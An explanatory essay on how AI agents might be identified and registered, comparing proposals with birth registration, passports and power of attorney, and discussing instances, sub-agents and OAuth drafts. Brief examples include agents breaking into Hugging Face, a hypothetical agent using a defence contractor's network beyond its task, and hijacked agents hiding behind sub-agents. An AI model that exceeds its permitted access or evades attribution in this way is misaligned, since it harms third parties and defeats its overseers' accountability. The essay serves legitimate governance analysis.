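# Identifying and Registering AI Agents: Lessons from Birth Registration, Passports and Identity Schemes

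## What civil registration does, and why it is being applied to AI agents

Civil registration is the official recording of births, marriages and deaths. Governments use the records to establish a person's identity, age and parentage, and over time they have come to base passports, identity cards, pensions and voting rolls on them. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as making purchases, filing documents or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. Researchers, standards bodies and some governments now propose a similar system for agents, which would give each one an identity, enter it in a register (the authoritative list of records) and tie it to someone accountable for what it does.

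These proposals respond to an ordinary problem, which is that records often don't show whether a person or their agent did something. Someone who wants an agent to renew their car insurance will often give it their password, or let it work in a browser where they are already logged in. If the agent buys the wrong policy, the insurer's records show that the customer bought it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two staff members of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats this as password sharing, an old bad habit that agents have made common again. It matters most in fields like banking and health care, where firms need to hold people to transactions that they might later deny having made. A programmer who runs an agent on a laptop under their own account has the same problem, because the system logs anything the agent deletes as deleted by the programmer.

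*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, calls the practice impersonation and recommends delegation instead. Under delegation, the agent presents a token, a small piece of signed data, that names both the user who gave the authority and the agent using it. The agent therefore needs its own identity.

Nobody can say with much confidence how often agents pass for their users. In July 2026 Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for more than a fifth of the web, reported that over half of internet traffic is now non-human. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear), the company's own account, presented this as a threshold that "agent traffic" had crossed. The figure is a poor measure of agents, though, because it covers bots of every kind, including the crawlers that collect text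 for AI companies. In June, 52% of the crawler requests that Cloudflare could sort by purpose were for training AI models.

Bots' share of web traffic also depends heavily on what is counted. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages in June, and The Stack's *AI is taking over the internet* puts the figure at 60.5% by August. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) counts web requests of all kinds and gives a figure of only about 35% for the third quarter. The number of requests also differs from the number of visitors, since one question to a research agent can set off something like twenty searches, as a researcher in IBM's *The web's top user?* points out.

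Traffic from AI agents that click links and fill in forms is growing very fast from a very small base. Osmonbekov cites the security firm HUMAN Security, which found that this traffic rose 7,851% in a year. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), which summarises the same firm's report, still puts it at a tiny percentage of the total. The true share may well be higher, since detection systems catch only traffic that declares itself automated or matches a known pattern, and an agent using an ordinary browser often does neither.

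### Identifier, credential, mandate

The term "agent identity" can cover identifiers, credentials and mandates, which long practice has mostly kept separate for people. For example, a woman who has moved abroad might want her brother to sell her flat at home. Her entry in her home country's birth register has a number, which is an identifier. It picks out one record but proves nothing by itself, since anybody who has seen it can repeat it. Her passport is a credential, which another party can check as proof by comparing the photograph with her face or reading the chip. The power of attorney she signs for her brother is a mandate, a recorded permission that specifies who may act for whom, in what matters, up to what limit and until when.

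The notary who handles the sale will ask the brother for his own passport and for the power of attorney. The power of attorney gives him the right to sell his sister's property, which the passport alone would not, and the passport lets the notary check that he is the man named in the power of attorney. In identity systems, the sister is called the principal, the person on whose behalf someone acts. The passport office is an issuer, which enters records and gives out identifiers or credentials. The notary is a relying party, who checks an identity before dealing with its holder.

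If an agent took the brother's place, its identifier would be a number or name, its credential would be a cryptographically signed token that the relying party's computer can check, and its mandate would be a signed record of what the principal allows. There would also be a deployer, the company or person that runs the agent and makes it available, which has no counterpart in the family story. The deployer may be neither the agent's principal nor the developer of the underlying model.

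Much of what agents carry today falls short of a credential. NIST notes that the fixed keys many developers give their agents do not prove identity, because anyone who obtains a key can use it. Mandates are more developed. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as *Provable Authority* (2026) describes it, the user signs a mandate bound to the contents of a particular transaction. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction between credentials and mandates, using the terms identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, and delegation, which limits the authority passed on.

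The distinction between identity and permission matters because a service can establish one without the other. Writing after a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, Flanagan (2026) argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software is making a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether to allow it. A service can also establish that an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave it, just as a train inspector can check a ticket without needing to know who bought it.

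### What states have registered people for

Officials in classical Athens and Rome and in imperial China kept records of people long before the modern state existed. Four later episodes are most relevant to AI agents, because each changed either who kept the records or what the records were for.

On 5 September 1538 Thomas Cromwell, Henry VIII's vicar-general, ordered the English clergy to record every baptism, marriage and burial. People suspected a tax, as Turvey recounts in *The history behind your birth certificate*. Cromwell explained, in a passage Szreter quotes in *The right of registration*, that the registers would prevent disputes over age, descent, inheritance and legitimacy, and would show "whether any person is our subject or no". But Orme (2026), in a *Book review* of a new history of the registers, writes that Cromwell gave no reason for the order, and suspects that he wanted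 to make sure baptisms, marriages and funerals all took place within the new Church of England. The two accounts may be compatible, if Cromwell issued the order without reasons and gave them later in reply to the tax rumour. If he did want to police baptism, he would have had good reason to talk about inheritance instead.

On 20 September 1792, France's Legislative Assembly transferred the registers of births, marriages and deaths from the Catholic clergy to municipal officials. It wanted these events to establish a person's civil status in law whatever their religion, and the state to know who its citizens were without depending on a church.

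England and Wales followed on 1 July 1837. Protestant dissenters, whom the Anglican registers had served badly, needed proof of birth and descent as much as anyone with property to inherit. Reformers also wanted reliable figures on death and disease, and registration provided them. By the 1870s, Szreter writes, British authorities knew more about their citizens' changing health than the governments of many countries do now.

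Passports have a different history because they control movement. European governments relaxed passport controls during much of the nineteenth century. Torpey's *The Invention of the Passport* traces how states brought the controls back as a temporary measure during the First World War and then kept them. Governments agreed on a standard form in 1920 through the League of Nations, according to TheCollector's *History of Travel*. The United States set up a universal passport system only after the war, as other countries tightened their borders and Congress restricted immigration. The Wilson Quarterly's *Paper Trails* mentions that "respectable" travellers took offence at the idea that their word was not enough.

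### Two accounts of the same registers

Civil registration has served inheritance, civil status, public health and border control, and historians have disagreed about which purpose to put first. For a long time, most of them emphasized the needs of the state. The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that rulers before modern times knew very little about the people they ruled, and that much of what modern states did was an effort to make society "legible" to officials. In passages reproduced by FEE, an American free-market foundation, and in *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), Scott lists taxation, conscription and the prevention of rebellion as the uses of this legibility.

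Torpey extended this idea to travel, arguing that states have taken for themselves the exclusive right to authorise movement. In an earlier paper, *Coming and Going*, he says that states "embrace" their populations, where other sociologists had said "penetrate". The word fits because an embrace takes in some people and leaves others out, and officials can do neither without knowing unambiguously who belongs.

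Scott thought Torpey made the controls sound too effective. He wrote in a review that the remarkable thing about the passport regime is how porous it is. In the preface to his second edition, Torpey replies that control was never complete and that people on foot are especially hard to control, but that trains and aircraft hold travellers in enclosed spaces where officials can check them.

Breckenridge and Szreter (2012) collected nineteen studies in *Registration and Recognition* that focus first on the person being registered. They argue that registration publicly recognises people as legal persons, and that entitlements depend on this recognition. In an extract printed in the British Academy Review (2013), they argue that an outside party has to register people because individuals cannot authorise and verify their own identity. Both the person and the state therefore have an interest in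 the record, and a passport is the clearest example.

Szreter's best case is early modern England. Laws of 1598 and 1601 obliged each parish to support its poor out of a local tax, which gave parishes a motive to claim that a pauper belonged elsewhere. Settlement laws from 1662 onwards set rules for deciding where people belonged, based on birth, residence and work. The parish register was enough to settle some of these disputes, so a labourer with an entry in it had something close to an enforceable claim on relief. Szreter also argues that this security made it easier for people to leave the land and move for work, and so helped England to industrialise. This second claim is less certain because it rests largely on comparing England with its neighbours, and England had other unusual institutions at the time, such as cheap local magistrates, that Szreter himself counts as part of the cause.

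Other registers are hard to classify as simply good or bad. Szreter concedes in History & Policy (2013) that the English registers probably began partly as a scheme to weaken the property rights of religious nonconformists. Post-apartheid South Africa could pay child support grants quickly because it built on the late-apartheid population register. The German occupiers of the Netherlands used existing population registers to round up Jews. Breckenridge's research on South Africa also complicates the view that registration gives states control. The apartheid state kept enormous quantities of records, but its control over people stayed weak because it could not manage them.

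De Vito (2013), in a review also titled *Registration and Recognition*, faults the editors only for trying to treat recognition as a separate subject. He argues that the same system relieves poverty and monitors citizens, and that the interesting question is how the balance shifts between regimes and between groups of people. The cases seem to support him. Torpey, too, now grants that identity papers are often useful to the people who carry them.

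Both accounts are about people, and they apply differently when the register lists software. Under present law, an agent has no inheritance to claim and no military service to avoid. If an agent register gives anyone recognition, it is the principal, whose agent a bank will now accept, or the other party to the transaction, who gains somebody to hold responsible. If it brings anyone under closer watch, that is also the principal. Flanagan compares knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing that they told an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out.

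### What an agent register would be for

Advocates of agent registration want it to establish liability, keep agents within limited authority, improve security, collect statistics, and let people know when they are dealing with a machine. Flanagan argues that reasons like these call for very different information, and that some may not require identifying the agent at all. Her example of an agent that books a trip is enough to test this claim.

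If the agent overspends, someone has to find out who the principal and the deployer were, what the principal had authorised and what the agent did in order to decide who bears the loss. The travel site does not need to see any of this at the time of booking, as long as the facts can be recovered later. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose a similar arrangement, which they compare to a licence plate. The agent shows an identifier that means little to an onlooker, but a registry can trace it to a legal person when there is cause. They worry about harm that nobody can trace. Investigators eventually traced the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to OpenAI, but a malicious deployer would take care to hide the connection.

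To prevent overspending, the site or the payment company needs to know the agent's mandate before the sale goes through. The mandate says how much the agent may spend on this trip, and that it may do so only until Friday. The principal's life history doesn't help with that check. A good record of who was responsible also does little to prevent the purchase if nobody reads the limit until the bill arrives.

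The site's security staff want to separate legitimate requests from malicious ones and keep their servers from being swamped, so they care about whether the credential is genuine and still valid, and how this particular running copy of the agent is behaving. The principal's name is weak evidence that a request is legitimate, because an attacker may have hijacked a reputable principal's agent.

A register used for statistics needs wide coverage but hardly needs names. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, an early and influential case for agent identifiers, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) seek information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, partly because some harms show up only in aggregate. In their example, companies let agents screen applicants, hold interviews and make hiring decisions. A bias in those decisions might be invisible at any one company but clear across a thousand.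 To find it, a researcher needs records with consistent categories and few gaps, whereas a court deciding a single claim needs only one complete record.

Disclosure requires the least information, only that the other party is a machine. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* lists this as something to verify separately from whom the agent acts for and what it may do, and Flanagan stresses that software can be labelled as an agent without identifying its user. The label can help the user, since a site that recognises an agent can offer it information in a form that is quicker to process. But the site can also use the label against the user's interests. Some businesses lose out when an agent compares prices and buys without seeing an advertisement, so they have a reason to want to know when a visitor is an agent.

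A register for liability could hold few facts and keep most of them closed to the public, while one for statistics would have to be broad but could omit names. A single register for all five purposes would tend to collect everything each one needs, and a different purpose would justify each field.

Officials have begun to compare identifying AI agents to civil registration, but they do not always say which purpose of registration they have in mind. On 10 August 2026 Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US Intelligence Community, told a defence intelligence conference that the government has no unified system across its agencies for identifying AI agents, and that success would depend on starting "with a common identity system". His office planned to start pilots that autumn. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity 'on its head'* (2026) described the requirement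 as, in essence, a digital birth certificate for people, devices and agents. That phrase comes from the reporter's summary, not a direct quotation from Cossa.

The article goes on to describe an identity that agencies use to determine what each agent may do. This is more than a birth certificate, which records that someone exists, and when and to whom they were born, but does not give them access to an intelligence agency. A closer human equivalent would be a staff pass linked to a list of permissions, issued by an employer who can revoke it. Still, the use of the phrase "birth certificate" shows how readily people in government compare registering agents to registering births, and Estonia has gone as far as planning a code for agents.

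### Where an agent is unlike a person

Civil registration relies on facts about people so obvious that the laws seldom mention them. A person is born once, cannot be in two places at once, changes slowly and usually lives for years. None of this holds for an AI agent. Hadfield and colleagues note that developers can fork an agent into different versions, clone it or merge it with another, so an agent register would have to create the one-to-one match between entries and individuals that a birth register gets almost automatically.

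An agent can also change overnight and keep its number. *SoulAuth* (2026), a design for an identity system covering people and long-lived agents, uses records that can establish that events before and after an agent moves to a new computing environment belong to the same identity. It acknowledges that these records do not settle whether an agent with a new model, memory or set of rules is still "the same mind". A bank that has dealt happily with an agent for a year could find it behaving quite differently the morning after an update, even though all its credentials are still valid. A ten-year passport is tolerable for people because their character rarely changes overnight.

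An instance is one running copy of an agent, such as a single session or a sub-agent started for one part of a task. Two instances of one agent may have little in common, even on the same day. Chan and colleagues point out that instances of the same system can have different tools and can behave differently because of their instructions. If the trip-booking agent starts a sub-agent to compare hotels, it is unclear whether a hotel's website is dealing with the software, the instance the traveller spoke to, or the new one.

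Parents in England have 42 days to register a birth, but some AI agents run for far less than a second. Hadfield and colleagues want an identity scheme that works for agents that exist for "20 milliseconds or 20 years", and an instance at the short end of that range will have done its work and stopped before a human registrar could start recording it. The deployer may not know that it ran, because as of 2024, according to Chan and colleagues, there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

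## Deciding what to register

Registrars of births seldom have trouble deciding what counts as one entry. A birth has a date, a place and usually one baby, and the registrar can ask the mother, or the midwife or doctor who was there. For twins and other multiple births, registrars in England and Wales also record the time of each birth, which distinguishes the entries and shows the order of birth.

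An AI agent has no single moment equivalent to birth. A developer trains a model over months and releases it. A deployer adds instructions and connects it to tools such as a browser or a payment account. A user signs up, then opens a session, and the session may start sub-agents. Any of these steps could count as the agent's beginning, and the number of agents to register depends on which one is chosen.

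*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a story set in 2030 to show how hard it can be to count agents. A householder lets a Claude agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult a service built on GPT-7, send out a cluster of small Qwen models and work with the Alexa that runs the house. Three months later the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The agent that approved this gave its name as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", but nobody claims it, and the Qwen agents stopped running long ago. The householder's Claude could count as one agent or, with its copies, as eighteen, depending on what a register treats as a unit.

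### Models and deployed systems

Trained models are the easiest thing to register. Developers release few of them, each has a known maker, and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the model's file) can identify the exact version. A bank that learns which model an agent uses can look up its test results and known weaknesses. The model's identity also stays the same until the developer retrains it, as Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity*, a survey of standards for agents.

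But every deployment of the same model shares that identity. If the investigators in the router story learned that the culprit ran on Claude 6.1, they would have narrowed the search only to everyone who uses that model. Hadfield and colleagues propose "model deployment cards", in which developers would report, perhaps every quarter, how their models behave after deployment. These reports would help anyone collecting statistics, but they wouldn't show whose agent did what.

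A deployed system is the model plus the instructions, tools and permissions a particular deployer has given it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that banks should keep records at this level, because this is where the risk arises and where someone can act on it. An agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials. The proposed record would name the model and its version, the surrounding software and its settings, the available tools, the credentials, the computing environment, the accountable owner and when this set-up was in force. For several agents working together, it would also cover who may delegate what to whom.

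A bank can act on a record like that. The record is less useful for a consumer assistant, because one deployed system may serve millions of people and the entry identifies the company but not the customer whose instructions caused the problem.

Governments that already register AI systems have mostly chosen something close to this unit. The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to register itself and the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. This applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Public bodies that use these systems must also register their use, but private firms that use them do not have to. Entries on policing and migration go into a section closed to the public. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed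 postponing the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for Annex III systems.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an entry in this database does not constrain what the system does when it runs or cover the data it acts on. The database also misses agents outside Annex III, "which are probably the majority". It would omit an agent that books trips, for example, and would list an agent that screens job applicants as one system, even if many employers were running copies of it.

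Since March 2022, China has required companies to file details of recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. A company has ten working days from launch to give the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, its name, the field of use, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. It then has ten working days to report any change. Rules that took effect in August 2023 extended the duty to generative AI services with the same kind of influence. Because the duty depends on influence over the public, it may not cover an agent that negotiates with suppliers. The filing also identifies the company and its service, but not the customers whose agents use it.

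Both schemes resemble type approval for cars, in which a regulator certifies a design before cars of that design go on sale. Type approval is useful, but it doesn't record individual cars, so it can't be used to identify the one that hit a cyclist.

### The instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much smaller unit, the instance. An instance corresponds to one user and one history of interaction, which in practice is roughly one chat session. Each instance would get its own ID because sessions of the same system can behave differently, and an attacker may hijack only one of them. The proposal is modelled on aircraft tail numbers, which identify one particular Boeing 747 but also lead to records about all 747s.

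An ID in this framework contains an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string made up of a code for the system and a code for the instance. An attribute is any information that might help somebody decide how to deal with the instance. Attributes can describe the instance's behaviour (such as past incidents), its properties (such as test results), its context (such as the instructions its deployer gave it) or its relationships (such as the instances it has started).

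An attribute can apply more or less broadly. A list of incidents, for example, might cover a single session, all of one user's sessions, or every session of the April 2024 version of GPT-4. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with three attributes: the system card (the developer's description of the system and its test results), a database of incidents involving the system, and links to the instances it came from and those that came from it.

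Access to this information depends on the reader's role. The user, the websites the instance visits and the other agents it talks to would receive the ID directly with each request. Auditors and regulators would get it from those parties or from records. Neither group needs to see everything. A government office might be able to read the user's name where a hotel could not, and a hotel might learn that the agent's instructions contain an attempt to defeat the agent's safeguards without seeing the rest of the instructions. The framework doesn't specify how long an ID should stay readable after the session ends, but it mentions, as a comparison, the fixed periods for which banks must keep records.

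Their most persuasive example is an agent that recommends films and products across many websites and starts to malfunction, posting spam on forums and overloading servers. Each website can block it, but the key it uses at one site doesn't identify it at others, so nobody sees that the complaints all concern the same agent. If the agent used the same ID on every site, the deployer would receive several reports about one instance and could shut it down.

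In another example, a fraudster's agent starts sub-agents with several deployers and has them make scam calls. The police follow links between the agents' IDs back to the first agent and its user. IDs help less in this example, because Chan and colleagues concede that the police could often get the same answer by tracing internet addresses, and that IDs might only save them time. They recommend limited experiments with IDs where agents can do the most harm, such as when they make large payments or contact real people, and do not want to bar agents without IDs from services altogether.

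A year later, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated identity binding from certification. Identity binding authenticates a person or company and links them to an agent or its actions. Certification backs up claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles sensitive data. The agent ID can hold and present both. The paper also widened the definition of an instance to include its tools and memory, and compared an instance to a process, the operating system's term for one running copy of a program.

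Linking every mouse click to an agent is probably infeasible, so the later paper also raises the question of whether it would be better to attribute groups of actions. A reasonable group might be a whole purchase, since that is what people dispute.

The schemes in both papers work only if somebody notices that a new instance exists. A deployer can issue an ID when a user clicks "new chat". But a user can paste an old conversation into a new session and so get a clean record, and a person who runs an agent on their own computer has no deployer to issue an ID. Otsuka and colleagues think nobody can enforce the uniqueness of instances without binding each one to particular hardware, since anyone with the weights can copy them and run many instances at once.

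### A program and its running copies

Engineers who write internet standards have run into the same problem. OAuth is the standard that lets an app act for someone at another service without their password. It has its own register, which gives each application a client identifier. Outlook has the same identifier on every laptop, and all copies of an agent product share one identifier, even when thousands are running at once. The minutes of a November meeting of the IETF's OAuth group note the need to point to "which install of a given app" a message concerns, and to have a name for such things (IETF, 2025).

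The matter was still open a year later. Flanagan reports that it came up at a joint session of the OAuth group and WIMSE, which works on identities for running software. Flanagan also admits that the field has not always distinguished precisely between a piece of software and one instance of it.

McGuinness's *Client instances are actors not new clients* uses an example to show how this affects an investigation. At 14:32 a copy of a product called planner-agent, acting for an employee named Alice, sends 80,000 customer records to an outside address. The log shows that Alice approved the access, that the token was valid and that planner-agent used it. It doesn't show which of the vendor's thousands of running copies made the call, or whether another copy had started that one. So the vendor can't switch off only the copy responsible, and may have to disable planner-agent for every customer.

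McGuinness proposes leaving the register of applications as it is and putting the running copy's identity in the token. McGuinness's July 2026 draft, *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, would give each running copy a unique identifier that stays the same for the copy's whole life and is never reassigned. The identifier must not derive from the agent's cryptographic key, so that an agent can change keys and remain the same agent. The parent draft, *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion*, lets an application name the issuers it trusts to vouch for its running copies. Both are individual proposals, and the IETF has not adopted either as a standard.

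*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which follows the WIMSE approach, treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software. Each agent would get exactly one identifier, which would stay the same for as long as the workload identity lasts. The credentials that prove this identity would expire quickly and be renewed automatically.

These proposals don't all define an instance, or running copy, in the same way. In the article about planner-agent, McGuinness says that a user's session is not an instance, because one running program can serve many customers. Chan and colleagues treat each session as an instance. A program serving 500 people at once is therefore one instance under the first definition and 500 under the second. Arbel and colleagues note that a conversation may also jump between chips in different parts of the world,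 so it can involve several machines. McGuinness's July draft allows an instance to be a session, a task or a running program.

A security team that wants to stop an attack needs to know which program to shut down, while a customer disputing a purchase needs to identify the session that contained the instructions. A deployer could log both and the connection between them, but if a register used only the word "instance", nobody would be able to compare its entries.

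Most organisations do not face this problem yet. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identity, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys.

### Forks, clones, mergers and sub-agents

A register that lists instances needs rules for what happens when instances split or combine. *IDs for AI Systems* has a rule for most cases, which the trip-booking agent can illustrate.

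If the traveller closes the session and reopens it the next day, the agent keeps its old ID, because anything that went wrong the day before may help explain what it does now. If the deployer prefers to issue a new ID, the new ID should link to the old one.

Now the traveller asks for a second version of the itinerary and carries on with both. This is a fork, and each branch gets its own ID with a link to the common ancestor. What happens in one branch no longer affects the other, unless they share something such as a bank account.

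The traveller might also pass a copy of the whole conversation to a friend, who continues it. The friend's copy counts as a new instance, again with a link to the original. Arbel and colleagues ask which of two copies is the original, and point out that a copy may include only the model, the model and its instructions, or the entire conversation as well. A register doesn't have to settle which is the original as long as both entries show where the instances came from, but it does need a rule for permissions. If the first agent had a mandate to spend €500 and the mandate was copied too, the two agents could spend €1,000 between them unless somebody tracks their combined spending under the mandate.

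If the two friends then combine their agents to plan one holiday, the merged agent gets a new ID that links to both originals, because they can keep running separately. The ID shows that the merged agent has two parents and possibly two principals, but not who pays if it makes a booking mistake.

Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on new examples, can alter the model's behaviour in every session. The system part of the identifier therefore changes and links to the earlier version.

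Sub-agents are the most common case and have the most detailed rules. In McGuinness's draft, a sub-agent that needs its own access must present evidence of its own identity, and the token it gets names both the sub-agent and the agent that started it. A sub-agent of the sub-agent adds another name. A hijacked agent cannot hide its identity by starting new agents, because its name stays in every token issued to the sub-agents below it. This holds only where everyone follows the draft. When a sub-agent runs on another company's platform, the chain of names depends on what the two companies have agreed.

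The links record an agent's genealogy, which Hadfield and colleagues want IDs to track, but some agents can still be missing from the record. A user could write a program that consults two agents from different deployers and combines their answers, and neither deployer would see that a third agent existed. Deployers could look for unrecorded links between agents by comparing what users type into different sessions, but Chan and colleagues think such an invasive method might be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

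Arbel and colleagues' deeper objection is that descent doesn't show who is acting together. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty. If each twin is content so long as either gets what she wants, punishing one still fails, and the law has to treat them as a single agent. The seventeen Claudes could be in either position. Two copies of the same model, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen, might cooperate or compete, and an observer would have to guess which from their behaviour.

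This objection is strong if registration is meant to deter the agents themselves, which Arbel and colleagues call "thick" identity. It is much weaker if registration is meant to find a human who answers for them, which they call "thin" identity. A family tree that ends in a named principal is enough to find that person, even if nobody knows what the agents were trying to achieve.

### An identity that outlasts the sessions

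The remaining option is to register something durable and let the models and sessions behind it change. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes one version, in which an agent's identity derives from that of the user it works for. Estonia's planned code, which would link agents to a person, is another.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) gives a technical version for agents that run for a long time. It divides an agent at time *t* into a part that carries its identity and a part that anyone can replace:

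$$\mathcal{P}_t = (I_t, M_t, B_t), \qquad \mathcal{E}_t = (R_t, H_t, D_t)$$

The lasting part, $\mathcal{P}_t$, consists of a representation of the agent's identity ($I_t$), its private memory and unfinished work ($M_t$), and its code, instructions, tools and policies ($B_t$). The replaceable part, $\mathcal{E}_t$, consists of the language model ($R_t$), the software that runs it ($H_t$) and the machine ($D_t$). On this view an agent can change its model and remain the same agent, much as a company keeps its registration number when it replaces its staff. The lasting part can change too, but whoever changes it must have the authority to do so, and a record must show each version and where it came from.

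Arbel and colleagues would go further and register a legal entity, the "A-corp", which humans own and AIs run. A public registry would list its owner and its cryptographic keys. Any action carrying the A-corp's certificate would count as the A-corp's own, whichever model or copy performed it, so nobody would have to count individual AIs. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to develop coherent goals over time, because those that give control to AIs with conflicting goals would waste their money and fail.

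That expectation is speculative. Ordinary companies can survive for decades with departments that work against each other, and a badly run A-corp could harm people before it failed. The registry is the more convincing half of the proposal, and it could exist without giving AIs control of a company.

A standing identity shows a relying party that someone is accountable for the agent, and it lets the agent build up a good or bad history across updates. It does not show which session acted, and it can mean very little if nobody checks the entries. The updated text of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) reports 530,266 agent registrations on public blockchains under a standard called ERC-8004 by 1 September 2026. Each registration proves that somebody created an identity, but not that it has a separate operator or that the agent does anything. The ratings meant to fill this gap are little better. On one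 blockchain, 108 addresses produced 29,626 of the ratings, and on another a single address produced all of them.

### An illustration: how many records?

Suppose each person in a country of 1.3 million, about the population of Estonia, has five agents, and each agent runs 20 sessions a day. These are invented round numbers.

1,300,000 people × 5 agents × 20 sessions = 130,000,000 instance records a day

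That is roughly the number of babies born worldwide in a year. A register of agents would need 6.5 million entries, and a register with one code per person would need 1.3 million, most of which would still be correct the next day. If each session started ten sub-agents, the daily figure would rise to 1.43 billion, but the other two figures would not change.

Checking the records would be harder than storing them. At a kilobyte each, the 130 million records would take up 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap drive. But registration has usually meant that somebody checks a claim before entering it. If officials spent one minute on each record, the country would need about 270,000 of them working eight-hour days, or a fifth of its population. Computers would therefore have to do all the checking, and they can verify that a deployer's signature is valid but not that the deployer told the truth.

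McGuinness reaches a similar conclusion with smaller numbers. A thousand agents that each start five short-lived sub-agents a day would produce about 1.8 million registrations a year, and the register would start to look like a stream of performance data. The relying party would also struggle to find the application it wanted to judge among thousands of entries that look alike.

This suggests keeping records in two layers. The register would hold the lasting facts: the principal, the deployer and each standing agent. Deployers would issue instance identifiers automatically and keep them in signed logs that link each session to its entry in the register. A court could then trace a disputed purchase back to a person without the state keeping a record of everyone's sessions. However, the court would have to rely on the deployer's log, and a dishonest deployer may not have kept one. For large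 payments or access to dangerous equipment, it might make sense to require deployers to keep a copy of the log with someone else.

The register can hold more information about some agents than others. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a proposal by Werbach for two levels of registration. Basic registration would give any agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would also record the agent's function, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy, and deployers would receive legal protections in return.

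### What to put in the entry

An English birth certificate gives the child's name and sex, the date and place of birth, and facts about the parents, such as their names and occupations. It also names the person who reported the birth. Registrars correct entries, and an adoption produces a new certificate, but for most people the document stays accurate for life because it describes a single past event.

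A workshop held by Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, in August 2026 produced an "agent profile" that instead describes an agent's present condition. Hadfield and colleagues list four components that should become standard. The first is a "bill of materials", which lists the agent's provider, the models it uses and the tests run on the agent or those models. The second is the principal, and the third is the authorisation, which sets out what the agent may do and who approved it. The fourth is any other information the context requires, such as a general statement of the agent's goal. The agent would carry a pseudonym, and a counterparty could ask the registry for only the parts of the profile it needed.

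Unlike the facts of a birth, nearly all of these can become wrong. The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Field | What makes it out of date | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The company closes or sells the product | Years |
| Principal | The agent changes hands, or a firm reorganises | Months to years |
| Model | The deployer upgrades it or switches to another | Weeks, sometimes during a session |
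| Test results | The model, instructions or tools change | The same day as the change |
| Authorisation | It expires, or the principal withdraws it | Hours to months |
| Intent | The agent starts a new task | Minutes |

Registering an agent's model is particularly awkward because people will want to rely on an entry that may be wrong. McGuinness's draft requires fresh evidence whenever an agent's main model changes, but the server that issues the tokens cannot detect when a deployer has skipped this step. A token issued before the change also still shows the old model until it expires. Even an accurate entry covers only the main model, and the agent may send some of its work to other models. Developers have not reliably kept test results up to date either. Chan and colleagues found that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card it published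 for the first version.

Intent changes fastest and reveals most about the principal, so it is a poor candidate for a permanent record. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) nevertheless proposes an identity that depends on properties such as the agent's current goal, model, skills and tools. This could help a computer decide what to allow at a given moment, but it would be a mistake for a register, because an identifier that changes with every task is no use for finding the agent that caused damage last week.

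Registries differ in how quickly they reflect changes. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares two formats in which agents describe themselves. With Google's Agent Card, a relying party may keep using an old copy until it fetches a new one. AgentFacts, from the NANDA project, gives each of the agent's network addresses its own time limit and can announce a withdrawal in under a second. The faster format suits authorisations but is unnecessary for the provider's name.

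A simpler precaution for the other fields is to date the entries, as birth certificates are dated. A father's occupation on a certificate from 1985 may be decades out of date, but it doesn't mislead readers, because they take it as his job at the time. A profile entry such as "this model, according to the deployer, on 3 December" would be just as hard to misread, and an investigator could still use it after the agent had moved to another model.

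## Deciding who issues the identity

For almost three hundred years, English courts trusted Church of England records most as proof of birth. The clergy recorded baptisms because those were the Church's concern, so a family that didn't have its babies baptised in the parish church often had no accepted proof of their birth dates or parentage. Baptists baptise only people old enough to profess their faith, and Quakers don't baptise at all. Catholic priests did baptise infants, but for long periods it was dangerous to keep a list of Catholic families.

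In the 1740s Protestant Dissenters set up their own proof of birth, a central registry at Dr Williams's Library in London. Parents deposited certificates there signed by people who had been present at the birth, and almost 50,000 births were registered. Dissenters probably went to this trouble because their chapels' own registers were not enough. In the late 1830s government commissioners collected and examined several thousand registers from outside the Church of England, but the ones they approved became properly admissible in court only after Parliament passed an Act in 1840.

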